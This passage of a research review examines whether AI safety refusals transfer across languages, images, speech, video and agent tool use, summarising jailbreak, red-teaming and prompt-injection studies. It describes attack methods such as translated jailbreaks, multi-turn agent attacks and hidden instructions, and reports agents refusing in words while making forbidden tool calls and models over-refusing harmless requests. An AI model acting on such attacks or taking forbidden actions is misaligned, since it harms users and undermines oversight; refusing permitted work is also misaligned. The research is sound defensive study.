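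However, the success rate in English rose by 15.3 points, even though the English script wasn't a translation. Unlike a fixed script, people can respond to what a model writes, which probably explains much of the rise in every language. Subtracting the English rise leaves no benefit from better translation in isiZulu or isiXhosa. That calculation is rough, because English had less room to rise and some languages had only about ten conversations per model. Success rates also varied widely between individual attackers, from 29% to 79% among the isiZulu speakers.

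The answers themselves provide better evidence of the translation problem. With the fixed scripts, models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa than in the other languages. Such replies lower the attack success rate even though no safeguard worked. Bad translation can also raise the measured rate. If it makes a harmful request look innocent, the model may answer the innocent version, and a judge that counts every answer as a success will record a jailbreak.

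*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 on a set of language tasks in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. If weak ability is part of what protects speakers of these languages, models could become more dangerous as they improve at the languages, and an apparently small safety gap could grow, unless refusals improve at the same rate. Similarly, GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to requests encoded in Base64 because it was better at understanding them.

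### Attacks tuned to English

Surprisingly, models were safer in Korean than in English in the main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS*. Lee and colleagues used 1,235 harmful prompts on subjects such as explosives, terrorism and fraud, most of them containing jailbreak techniques, and had professional translators put them into Korean. For prompts that mention particular places or institutions, they also made versions that replaced American details with Korean ones.

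Each prompt comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains particular harmful content. The questions have weights from 1 to 3 according to severity, and three AI judges vote on each one:

risk score = total weight of the questions answered yes ÷ total weight of all questions × 100

If a prompt has three questions with weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer containing only the first two kinds of harmful content scores 50, since (1 + 2) ÷ 6 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0.

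Across 14 models, the average weighted risk score was 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. This doesn't mean that models complied with 10.2% fewer requests. Replacing American details with Korean ones lowered the score by about 4.5 points.

Lee and colleagues then removed the jailbreak techniques and asked for the same harmful things in one or two plain sentences. Korean's average advantage, now measured as the share of requests that models complied with, almost vanished, at 0.9 points. Models split into groups:

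| Models | Compliance with direct requests in Korean |
|---|---|
| Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 4.5 points lower than in English |
| Five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.0 points higher than in English |
| Four Korean models | From about the same to 15.0 points lower |

The jailbreak prompts could be misleading. When prompts contained jailbreaks, Mistral Large 3's risk score fell by 28 points, the largest fall of any model, but it is one of the open-weight models that complied more often in Korean when asked directly.

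The likely reason is that red-teamers had refined the jailbreaks by trying them repeatedly on American models. Such attacks can depend on details of English wording that are lost in translation. Jailbreaks developed in Korean might work much better. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korea worked better than direct translations, although CAGE used different prompts and scoring.

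Studies that translate famous English jailbreaks to test safety in other languages may make English look weak by comparison, even if developers have put most of their effort into defending it. This is because English has the most published attacks and the attacks best suited to it. Direct requests avoid this bias, which is a reason to trust the MultiJail results more than results from translated jailbreaks.

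The closed models' extra caution in Korean extends to harmless requests, and some models refused up to about twice as many of these in Korean as in English. Over-refusal doesn't fully explain the safer results in Korean, because when Lee and colleagues looked only at answers that weren't refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean than in English.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found a similar loss of helpfulness in four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They put harmless questions that sound sensitive to each model and to a copy whose refusals had been removed, and a judge chose the more helpful answer without considering safety. In most of the five other languages they tested, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English. In many cases it also prevented fewer harmful answers. A low rate of harmful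 answers in another language is therefore good news only if the model still answers harmless questions properly.

### Why refusals might carry over

If a model represents the same idea similarly in every language, safety training in English could teach it to refuse harmful requests in languages the training never covered. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked inside three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) to find where this transfer fails.

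On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. MultiJail includes only one of the six, Swahili. The models rarely refused harmless requests in either group, so they were still following instructions.

As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives a direction pointing from harmless to harmful, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harm score. When they removed this direction from the models' processing, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

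The same score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But scores in low-resource languages were lower overall. Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 10. In English, harmless prompts score about 2 and harmful ones about 12, so the model refuses the right ones. In Khmer, they score about 0 and 8. The two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but neither reaches 10, and the model answers both. (These numbers are invented.)

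Artificially strengthening the signal restored many of the missing refusals. Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to adjust the cut-off and decide when to strengthen the signal. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. If so few examples can help this much, technical difficulty is a poor reason to leave a known language unprotected.

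Whether a safety fix in one language helps in others depends on the model. In Gemma, a classifier adjusted with examples from one low-resource language was almost as accurate on the others (0.908 compared with 0.912, where 1 is perfect). In Llama, accuracy dropped from 0.804 on the adjusted language to 0.628 on the others. Public research on Swahili could therefore protect Khmer speakers in one company's model and do much less for them in another's.

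In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from models of similar size. They measured how much of the English refusal signal survived in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% survived in nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

The two findings are partly compatible, since a weak signal can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The methods also differ, as Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and reported their main results at one fixed layer of each model, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer where the direction most affected refusals. But some of Oppong and colleagues' signals were negative, including Amharic in Llama. Harmful prompts there scored slightly lower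 for harm than harmless ones on the English scale, which a weak signal can't explain. They also didn't check whether the models actually refused, so their results show less about behaviour.

All this evidence comes from small models whose internals researchers can inspect. Larger models may share more between languages, which would help explain why most of them have no gap on MultiJail. But outsiders can't run the same analysis on closed models.

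### What an average hides

A model can do well on average across languages and still be dangerous in one of them. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong and colleagues added the lowest score to published results for four older models in up to ten languages. A higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Average score | Lowest score | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
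| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average, but PaLM-2 is safer in its worst language than ChatGPT is in its own. Vicuna does much worse in Bengali than its average suggests. Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its true worst score could be lower. Anthropic's single score for seven languages could also hide a poor result in one of them.

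A model's worst-language score is reliable only if testers use enough prompts in each language. Suppose a model's true safety score is 90% in each of ten languages, and testers use 75 prompts per language. The lowest measured score would typically be about 85% through chance alone. Testers should repeat the test in the lowest-scoring language with new prompts before concluding that the model is less safe in that language.

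Developers often publish nothing that would let anyone check this. Yong and colleagues reviewed reports on 24 models near the top of a public leaderboard in 2025. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Unless the other developers did this work without reporting it, the small gaps in the MultiJail replication mean that safety training in a few languages carried over to many.

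A developer that reports multilingual safety work can still leave its models vulnerable in some languages. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Llama 3.1-8B, a model in that family, had the largest gap in the replication. Yong and colleagues observe that developers mostly red-team the languages they have fine-tuned a model on, although people use and adapt the models in many others.

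Future benchmarks may repeat this pattern. Azime and colleagues ranked African languages by how ready they are for safety testing, based on the amount of available text, models' existing performance, national AI policies and the number of speakers. They put all but 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages straight into the lowest category, mostly because a standard translation dataset doesn't include them. Researchers who follow the ranking will start with the languages that models already handle best, where refusals are probably most likely to carry over from English.

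## Are images, speech and video less well defended than text?

Many models now accept images, audio and video, but published attacks and benchmarks still mostly use text. If defences follow those attacks and benchmarks, a request that a model refuses in text should succeed more often as a photograph of the same words or as a voice message. However, in most newer models, refusals carried over to MultiJail's low-resource languages, so they might carry over to other media too.

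### How a picture reaches the part that refuses

Before a language model can process an image, a separate component called an encoder turns it into lists of numbers, and another layer converts these into the form the model uses for words. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually do safety training on text. The model therefore learns to refuse the number patterns that harmful sentences produce, but a harmful image may produce different ones.

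*MMAligner* (2026) describes an internal boundary that the model learns from text, separating requests it refuses from requests it answers. Harmful text requests mostly fall on the refusing side, but harmful requests that include an image often fall on the answering side. Something similar happens in low-resource languages, where the model registers the harm too weakly to refuse.

If a weak signal is the problem, strengthening it should help. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers added the internal signal that accompanies refusals of harmful text while the models processed risky image requests they had failed to refuse. This made the models much more inclined to refuse those requests, with a smaller effect on harmless ones. *Harnessing Textual Refusal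 Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal signals learned from text work on images. However, images pushed the signal towards refusal whatever they showed, so the researchers had to subtract this common shift before the signal could separate harmful images from harmless ones.

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much carries over by giving extra safety training to MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open-weight model that accepts text, images and sound. They used four public datasets, one at a time. The table shows attack success rates, counting only requests that the model understood.

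| Extra safety training | Text | Words in an image, with text | Speech, with text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text only (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Images and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| Images and text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

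Text-only training with the better of the two text datasets cut attack success by 22 points for images and 23 points for speech, but attacks in both media still succeeded far more often than in text. Training on images protected the model against written requests as well as text-only training did, and it cut attack success for speech to 17% even though the datasets contained no sound. A developer that trained only on text would therefore leave a large gap, but adding images would close much of it, including for speech.

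Text-only training may also fail to affect the pictures a model produces. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers taught the image generator Janus-Pro an unusual name for feet, then trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of them. It refused requests that used the ordinary word, but only 24% of those that used the unusual name, and it could still draw feet as well as before. The researchers created this loophole on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such loopholes are in commercial models.

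### 363 scenarios, with and without an image

The data company Appen ran a large comparison of text and image prompts using human raters, reported in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). Experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios involving illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour, each with and without an image. Native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team sent every version to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni.

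Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether the prompt had included an image. The total number of ratings was:

363 scenarios × 2 versions × 2 languages × 4 models × 9 raters = 52,272

Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text alone and 24.4% with an image. These rates include answers that raters considered only mildly harmful, because any rating above 1 counted as a success. After allowing for differences between prompts and raters, Ford and colleagues found no reliable average difference between text-only and image attacks. In English, only Pixtral Large had a reliable gap, with attacks succeeding more often with text alone (55.4%) than with an image (45.5%).

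Images therefore weren't less well defended than text on average. However, many of the image prompts hardly tested how models handle harmful images. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, the picture was harmless and the accompanying text was harmful, so refusals learned from text could still work. Only the other 152 (42%) put the harm in the image. Of these, 89 placed the harmful text inside the picture, and 63 combined a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

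Even so, putting the words in the picture didn't seem to help attackers. The odds of success in those scenarios were about half the odds in scenarios with a harmless picture and harmful text. Each scenario used only one method, so the difference could be due to the requests themselves rather than the method.

The two versions of a scenario also weren't always equivalent. One prompt asked for a pop singer's home address. The text version named the singer, while the image version showed a photograph. A model that declines to identify people from photographs would not answer the image version, even if it would give out the address of a named singer.

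### From one generation of models to the next

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had already tried the same scenarios on an earlier generation of models, so the two generations can be compared in English. Text has been studied more heavily than images. In the last column, a positive number means text improved more than images did.

| Models | Text attacks | Image attacks | Extra improvement in text |
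|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1% → 17.7% | 8.4% → 18.6% | +22.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 14.3% → 11.6% | 7.0% → 10.9% | +6.6 points |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6% → 55.4% | 61.2% → 45.5% | −7.5 points |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9% → 30.5% | 45.4% → 31.9% | −12.1 points |

The attention explanation predicts positive numbers. The numbers are positive for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Mistral and Alibaba, and the average across the four is only 2.4 points in favour of text. Perhaps the two American companies follow public red-teaming more closely, but four pairs of models are too few to establish that.

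Neglect is also a poor explanation for the GPT result. If OpenAI had ignored images, attacks using them should have worked about as often as before, but they worked more than twice as often. GPT-4o may have refused too many image requests, including harmless ones, and OpenAI may have made GPT-5 refuse fewer. Harmless image requests could have tested this, but neither study included any.

In three of the four families, the medium that started out weaker improved more, and text and images ended up within 1.5 points of each other. This could be because developers now train on text and images together, or because refusals carry over better between the two in newer models. In the fourth family, Pixtral, the two rates started close together and ended ten points apart.

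The comparison has other weaknesses. With only two generations, nobody can check whether text and image safety were already following different trends. Benchmarks such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench had also already tested attacks through images. Some of the successors are rather different products. For example, Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni handles sound as well as images.

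### Could the raters have produced the pattern?

The earlier study used 17 raters, who gave 47,408 ratings. The later one used nine for English, chosen from a pool of 12 to match the Spanish panel in age and gender. The two papers also define success differently. Ford and colleagues count every rating above 1 as a success. Van Doren and Ford describe the success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response from any model. Taken literally, that definition couldn't give a separate rate for each model, so it is probably badly worded. But if a prompt counted as a success whenever a single rater saw harm in the answer, the earlier study's rates would be too high by the later study's standard.

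The later paper gives the older rates to an extra decimal place, which suggests the team went back to the original data. The paper doesn't report whether they rescored the answers.

For both GPT and Claude, the text and image rates moved in opposite directions, whereas a stricter panel or a looser definition should push both rates in the same direction. Raters in both studies also didn't know which prompts had included an image, so they are unlikely to have judged the two kinds of prompt by different standards. Differences in scoring could therefore distort the size of the changes, but they probably didn't cause the rates to move in opposite directions.

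With 363 scenarios, Claude's changes of three or four points could be due to chance in which scenarios the red-teamers happened to write, but GPT's changes are too large for that. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so a second run might have given somewhat different rates.

### Images in Spanish

Attacks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English overall, at 22.6% compared with 27.8%, but not on every model.

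| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. A more lenient Spanish panel could have lowered every model's rate in Spanish, but it couldn't easily have lowered Pixtral's while raising Qwen's.

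Ford and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks relying on language, such as role play, are less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks using harmful images are more effective. They infer that safety training handles words and pictures through separate mechanisms. But image attacks overall succeeded less often in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%).

The reported gain is relative. The odds of success were about 1.4 times as high for scenarios with a harmful picture as for those with text inside a picture in English, and about 2.2 times as high in Spanish. That ratio could rise even if harmful pictures worked less often in Spanish than in English, as long as the success of text inside pictures fell more. The figures for role play are also relative, to attacks that add distracting noise. These figures are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

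The red-teamers also wrote every attack in English first, so translation may have made some of them less effective, as with the Korean jailbreaks. In Spanish, text and image rates differed by at most 2.6 points on any model.

### The same requests in speech

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models the same English and Chinese requests as text and as synthetic speech. Some requests are plainly harmful. Others ask the model to repeat, format, check or save a credential such as an account number or password, and any answer that restates it counts as a leak. The refusal rates in the table are for English, and the leak rates combine both languages.

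| Model | Harmful requests refused, text | Harmful requests refused, speech | Credentials leaked, text | Credentials leaked, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 68.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 66.8% | 62.9% |

The models' refusal of plainly harmful requests carried over almost completely from text to speech, and the Gemini models refused more often in speech. But the Gemini models also leaked credentials more often in speech, while the two open-weight models leaked slightly less. The leak count may exaggerate the danger, because someone who asks a model to format their own account number often has a good reason. That is equally true in text, so it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro's leak rate rose from 24% in text to 78% in speech.

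A smaller comparison also found no consistent disadvantage for speech. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to spoken requests and Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to written ones, but both differences were small.

Jailbreaks often work better in text than in speech. Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of single-message English jailbreaks in writing and 47.7% in speech, though Kimi-Audio refused more of them in writing. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five models that accept both text and audio. All five refused most plain harmful requests in either medium, and written jailbreaks had the highest average success rate. Written jailbreaks converted to speech worked as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better.

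Research on text therefore also produces some of the best attacks on speech. This makes media harder to compare, because a model that resists attacks designed for audio may only have faced weak ones. Hardening a model against written jailbreaks may also help protect it against spoken ones.

### Video and combined media

Video looks less well defended than speech, at least in small models. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 5,020 videos from three public benchmarks. Attacks that asked a harmful question in text alone succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Adding a harmful video to the same question raised the average to 35.8%. The rate rose in five of the six models and fell slightly in MiniCPM-o 4.5. Pairing the harmful video with a question that looked harmless raised the average to 48.3%.

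The models correctly labelled what the videos showed 81% to 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that harm in a video produces a weaker internal refusal signal than harm in text. Their result for InternVL3.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because adding the video to a harmful question raised both the refusal signal, from 3.7 to 30.2, and attack success, from 9.0% to 35.7%.

When the researchers gave the models a simple written instruction to summarise the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer, the 48.3% rate fell to 0.8%. Four of the models then refused over 90% of the requests, so the instruction might also make them refuse harmless ones. Still, technical difficulty can't be the main reason developers hadn't fixed this weakness in models of this size.

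Pan and colleagues ran the broadest test of larger commercial models. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, images, video and sound, alone or together. Five AI judges voted on each answer. The table shows average attack success rates for Google's models, again counting only requests that the model understood.

| Model | One medium | Text plus one other medium | Text and sound with an image or video |
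|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |

The first column averages the results for text, images, video and sound used alone, so it doesn't isolate text. But all four models were weaker when a request combined several media, and few public benchmarks had tested such requests.

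The change between generations is harder to explain by public attention. On requests that combined text and sound with an image or video, the Pro model got 16 points worse while the Flash model got 8 points better. The same company built both models with access to the same public research, so something else must have caused at least part of the difference.

### Risks that only the sound reveals

Some spoken requests are harmless in wording and risky only because of who is speaking or listening. In one *VoxSafeBench* test, a child asks how to use a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child's voice in 39.5% of such cases and GPT-4o-Audio in none. When the researchers instead added a written note that the speaker was a child, the best result from three text models was 92.5%.

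According to Wang and colleagues, no earlier benchmark covered requests whose words and sound call for different responses. The poor results fit the attention explanation, since this kind of risk had not been tested. But Gemini 3 Pro did much better on another new test. When someone asked about a sensitive subject while other people were audible nearby, it warned the user or held back 94.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio. The researchers had told all the models that sound might matter, so they might do worse in ordinary use.

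### A voice attack that stopped working

There is one possible case of a developer strengthening its defences in a medium after outsiders attacked it. Researchers had published voice jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4o. When *AHELM* (2025) repeated these attacks, OpenAI's audio models refused 97% to 99% of them, and the paper suggests OpenAI may have patched the weakness.

Another result in *AHELM* makes a patch specific to speech less likely. When separate software transcribed the recordings and passed the words to the text version of GPT-4o, that system also refused 98% to 99% of them. So refusals learned from text could have been enough, if they carried over to sound. *AHELM* also has no results for the model that the original researchers attacked, so we can't tell from it when the improvement happened.

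Google could have read the same research, but its Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53% of the attacks, and several generations of its Flash models refused between 27% and 32%. Some of the other answers may have been harmless. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports a similar counterexample for images, in which the published FigStep attack still worked on Meta's Llama 4 models.

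## Are AI agents less well defended than chatbots?

Refusals learned from text carried over to many other languages and, less reliably, to images and speech. In an agent, they also have to carry over to actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. An agent can fail by carrying out a harmful request that a chatbot would refuse, or by obeying instructions hidden in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. Developers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent prompt injection, because the victim is usually their own customer.

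### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, education and law. The harmful requests were for protected information such as patient records, some made plainly and some with a jailbreak. Each model was tested under three sets of standing instructions: a neutral set, one with an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one with encouragement to use tools freely. The study has 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with harmful requests.

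A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden ones. It also checked whether the model's final message refused the request without revealing personal data. The first three columns of figures show how often a model made no forbidden call. The last column shows how often it refused in words but made a forbidden call.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, told to check | No forbidden call, encouraged to use tools | Refused but acted, neutral |
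|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% |

The mismatch between words and actions was largest in GPT-5.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use, it refused in words in 266 runs but still made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The share for Claude was 7%.

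This can happen because an agent may call several tools before it writes its final message. It can fetch patient records from a database, read them and only then decline to hand them over. The message looks like a safe refusal, even though the agent has already accessed the records.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest a deeper cause. Safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, and a model may choose its tool calls through a partly separate process. In some runs, GPT-5.2 redacted personal details in its message but passed them to a tool. Claude failed differently. In one run, it identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning but still requested four secret credentials, on the grounds that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary.

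The two processes can't be fully separate, though, because written instructions do influence tool calls. All six models made forbidden calls less often when told to check authorisation.

Claude's lead is also hard to interpret because, under neutral instructions, it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, every model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But using no tools may be the right response to a harmful request, so excluding those runs could discard Claude's best refusals.

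The paper concludes that safety in text doesn't transfer to tool calls. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because every run included tools. Measuring how much safety the models lost by becoming agents would require testing the same models on the same requests as plain chatbots.

### The same models in conversation and at work

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. The company tested its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on harmful requests in conversation. It then had an AI attacker try to talk each model, working as an agent, into harmful actions over at most 15 messages. The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the 11 kinds of harm that both tests cover.

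| Model | Failed to refuse in conversation | Complied as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 15% | 47% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 17% | 44% |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 10% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 42% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 29% | 4% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. In the conversation test, Reflection AI counted any attempt at an answer as a failure, even if the model withheld the dangerous details. The agent test used different requests and a more persistent attacker.

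These differences should push every model's results in roughly the same direction, but six of the 13 models failed less often as agents, six failed more often and one was about level. GPT-OSS-120B refused more reliably than Kimi K3 in conversation but was far more compliant as an agent. A good refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with tools, though agents aren't always weaker than chatbots.

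### Longer conversations and other languages

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when a user pursues a harmful task over several messages. Its system, STING, uses an AI attacker that can try up to ten plans, each with up to ten messages. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

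| Model | Single request | STING |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

STING's score is the best result from all the plans it tried, so some of the rise comes from extra chances. The number of messages alone doesn't explain the rest, because an earlier multi-message attack built for chatbots did worse than simply asking, scoring between 2.2 and 27.0 on the same models with up to five plans. A developer that tested its agents only with attacks from the chatbot literature could badly underestimate the danger.

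The single-request scores don't fit the attention explanation well. AgentHarm's requests were public before any of these five models came out, so their developers could have trained them on the same wording. Even Claude, the safest of the five, did some of the harmful work.

Talokar and colleagues also ran STING on three of the models in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each language, they estimated how likely a new plan was to succeed compared with English. Of the 18 comparisons, 13 showed no reliable difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. This seems to be mainly because Qwen3-Next used tools clumsily in those two languages and left harmful jobs unfinished, not because it was better at refusing.

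The models did harmless tasks about equally well in every language, so weak ability is unlikely to be masking a large safety gap. The results agree with the rerun of MultiJail, in which most newer models were about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. GPT-5.1 was much less safe in Hausa than in English when it answered questions, but showed no reliable difference in any of these six languages. None of the six is African, however, so both findings may be right.

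A written safety instruction helped here too, cutting Qwen3-Next's scores on harmful tasks by 37% on average and its scores on harmless ones by 6%. Meta's Prompt Guard, a guard model for jailbreaks and prompt injections, cut the harmful scores by less than 4% in every language. If a paragraph of instructions can cut scores on harmful tasks by over a third, technical difficulty doesn't explain why the models were this easy to misuse.

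### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

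The paper's own success rates are higher, apparently because they are calculated per user session instead of per attempt. Direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time and hidden instructions 27.1%. The difference was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% and 36.8%. Entrants could choose their approach, so the two groups of attacks may have differed in skill or effort. But a gap this large suggests that in early 2025 agents were much worse at ignoring hidden instructions than at refusing a malicious user.

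More capable models were only slightly safer. On selected attacks from this competition, the UK AI Security Institute found a weak link between models' scores on a science test and their robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of the same size in a later Gray Swan competition. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.74) to a weak positive one (0.29), so capability may matter more than the estimate suggests. But capability clearly isn't the only factor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

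The later competition covered only prompt injection. To succeed, an attack normally had to leave no sign in the agent's reply. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates can't show progress since the first competition, because the rules and scenarios changed. They probably overstate how often a typical real attacker would succeed on one attempt, since entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had developers' filters switched off. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

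### Did the most-tested tools become the safest?

Prompt injection is a good test of the attention explanation because research on agents has grown quickly. Li and colleagues count 40 agent-safety benchmarks by early 2026, two of them from 2023, with the fastest growth in 2025. If public attention drives defences, resistance to injection should have improved over that period, most of all in the tools that researchers tested most.

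Dziemian and colleagues list six earlier benchmarks that test agents against hidden instructions. Four involve ordinary software tools, such as email and banking services, and two involve agents that operate a computer screen or browser. None covers coding agents, so under the attention explanation coding should be the weakest setting, but it was the strongest in the competition.

| Setting | Earlier injection benchmarks | Attack success rate in the competition |
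|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tools | 4 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 2 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 0 | 2.51% |

The difference may lie partly in the scenarios. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while a language model simulated some of the ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, developers were including coding work in safety training before there was much of a public benchmark for it. Six benchmarks are also a crude measure of attention, because researchers had already written about injection attacks on coding tools.

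Rates are available for successive Anthropic models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers browsing and computer use. The coding rates come from a Digital Applied (2026) article on the Fable 5 system card.

| Tool | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, without added safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.4% | Mythos Preview: 0.7% |
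| Browser, with added safeguards | Opus 4.6: 7.4% | Mythos Preview: 0% |
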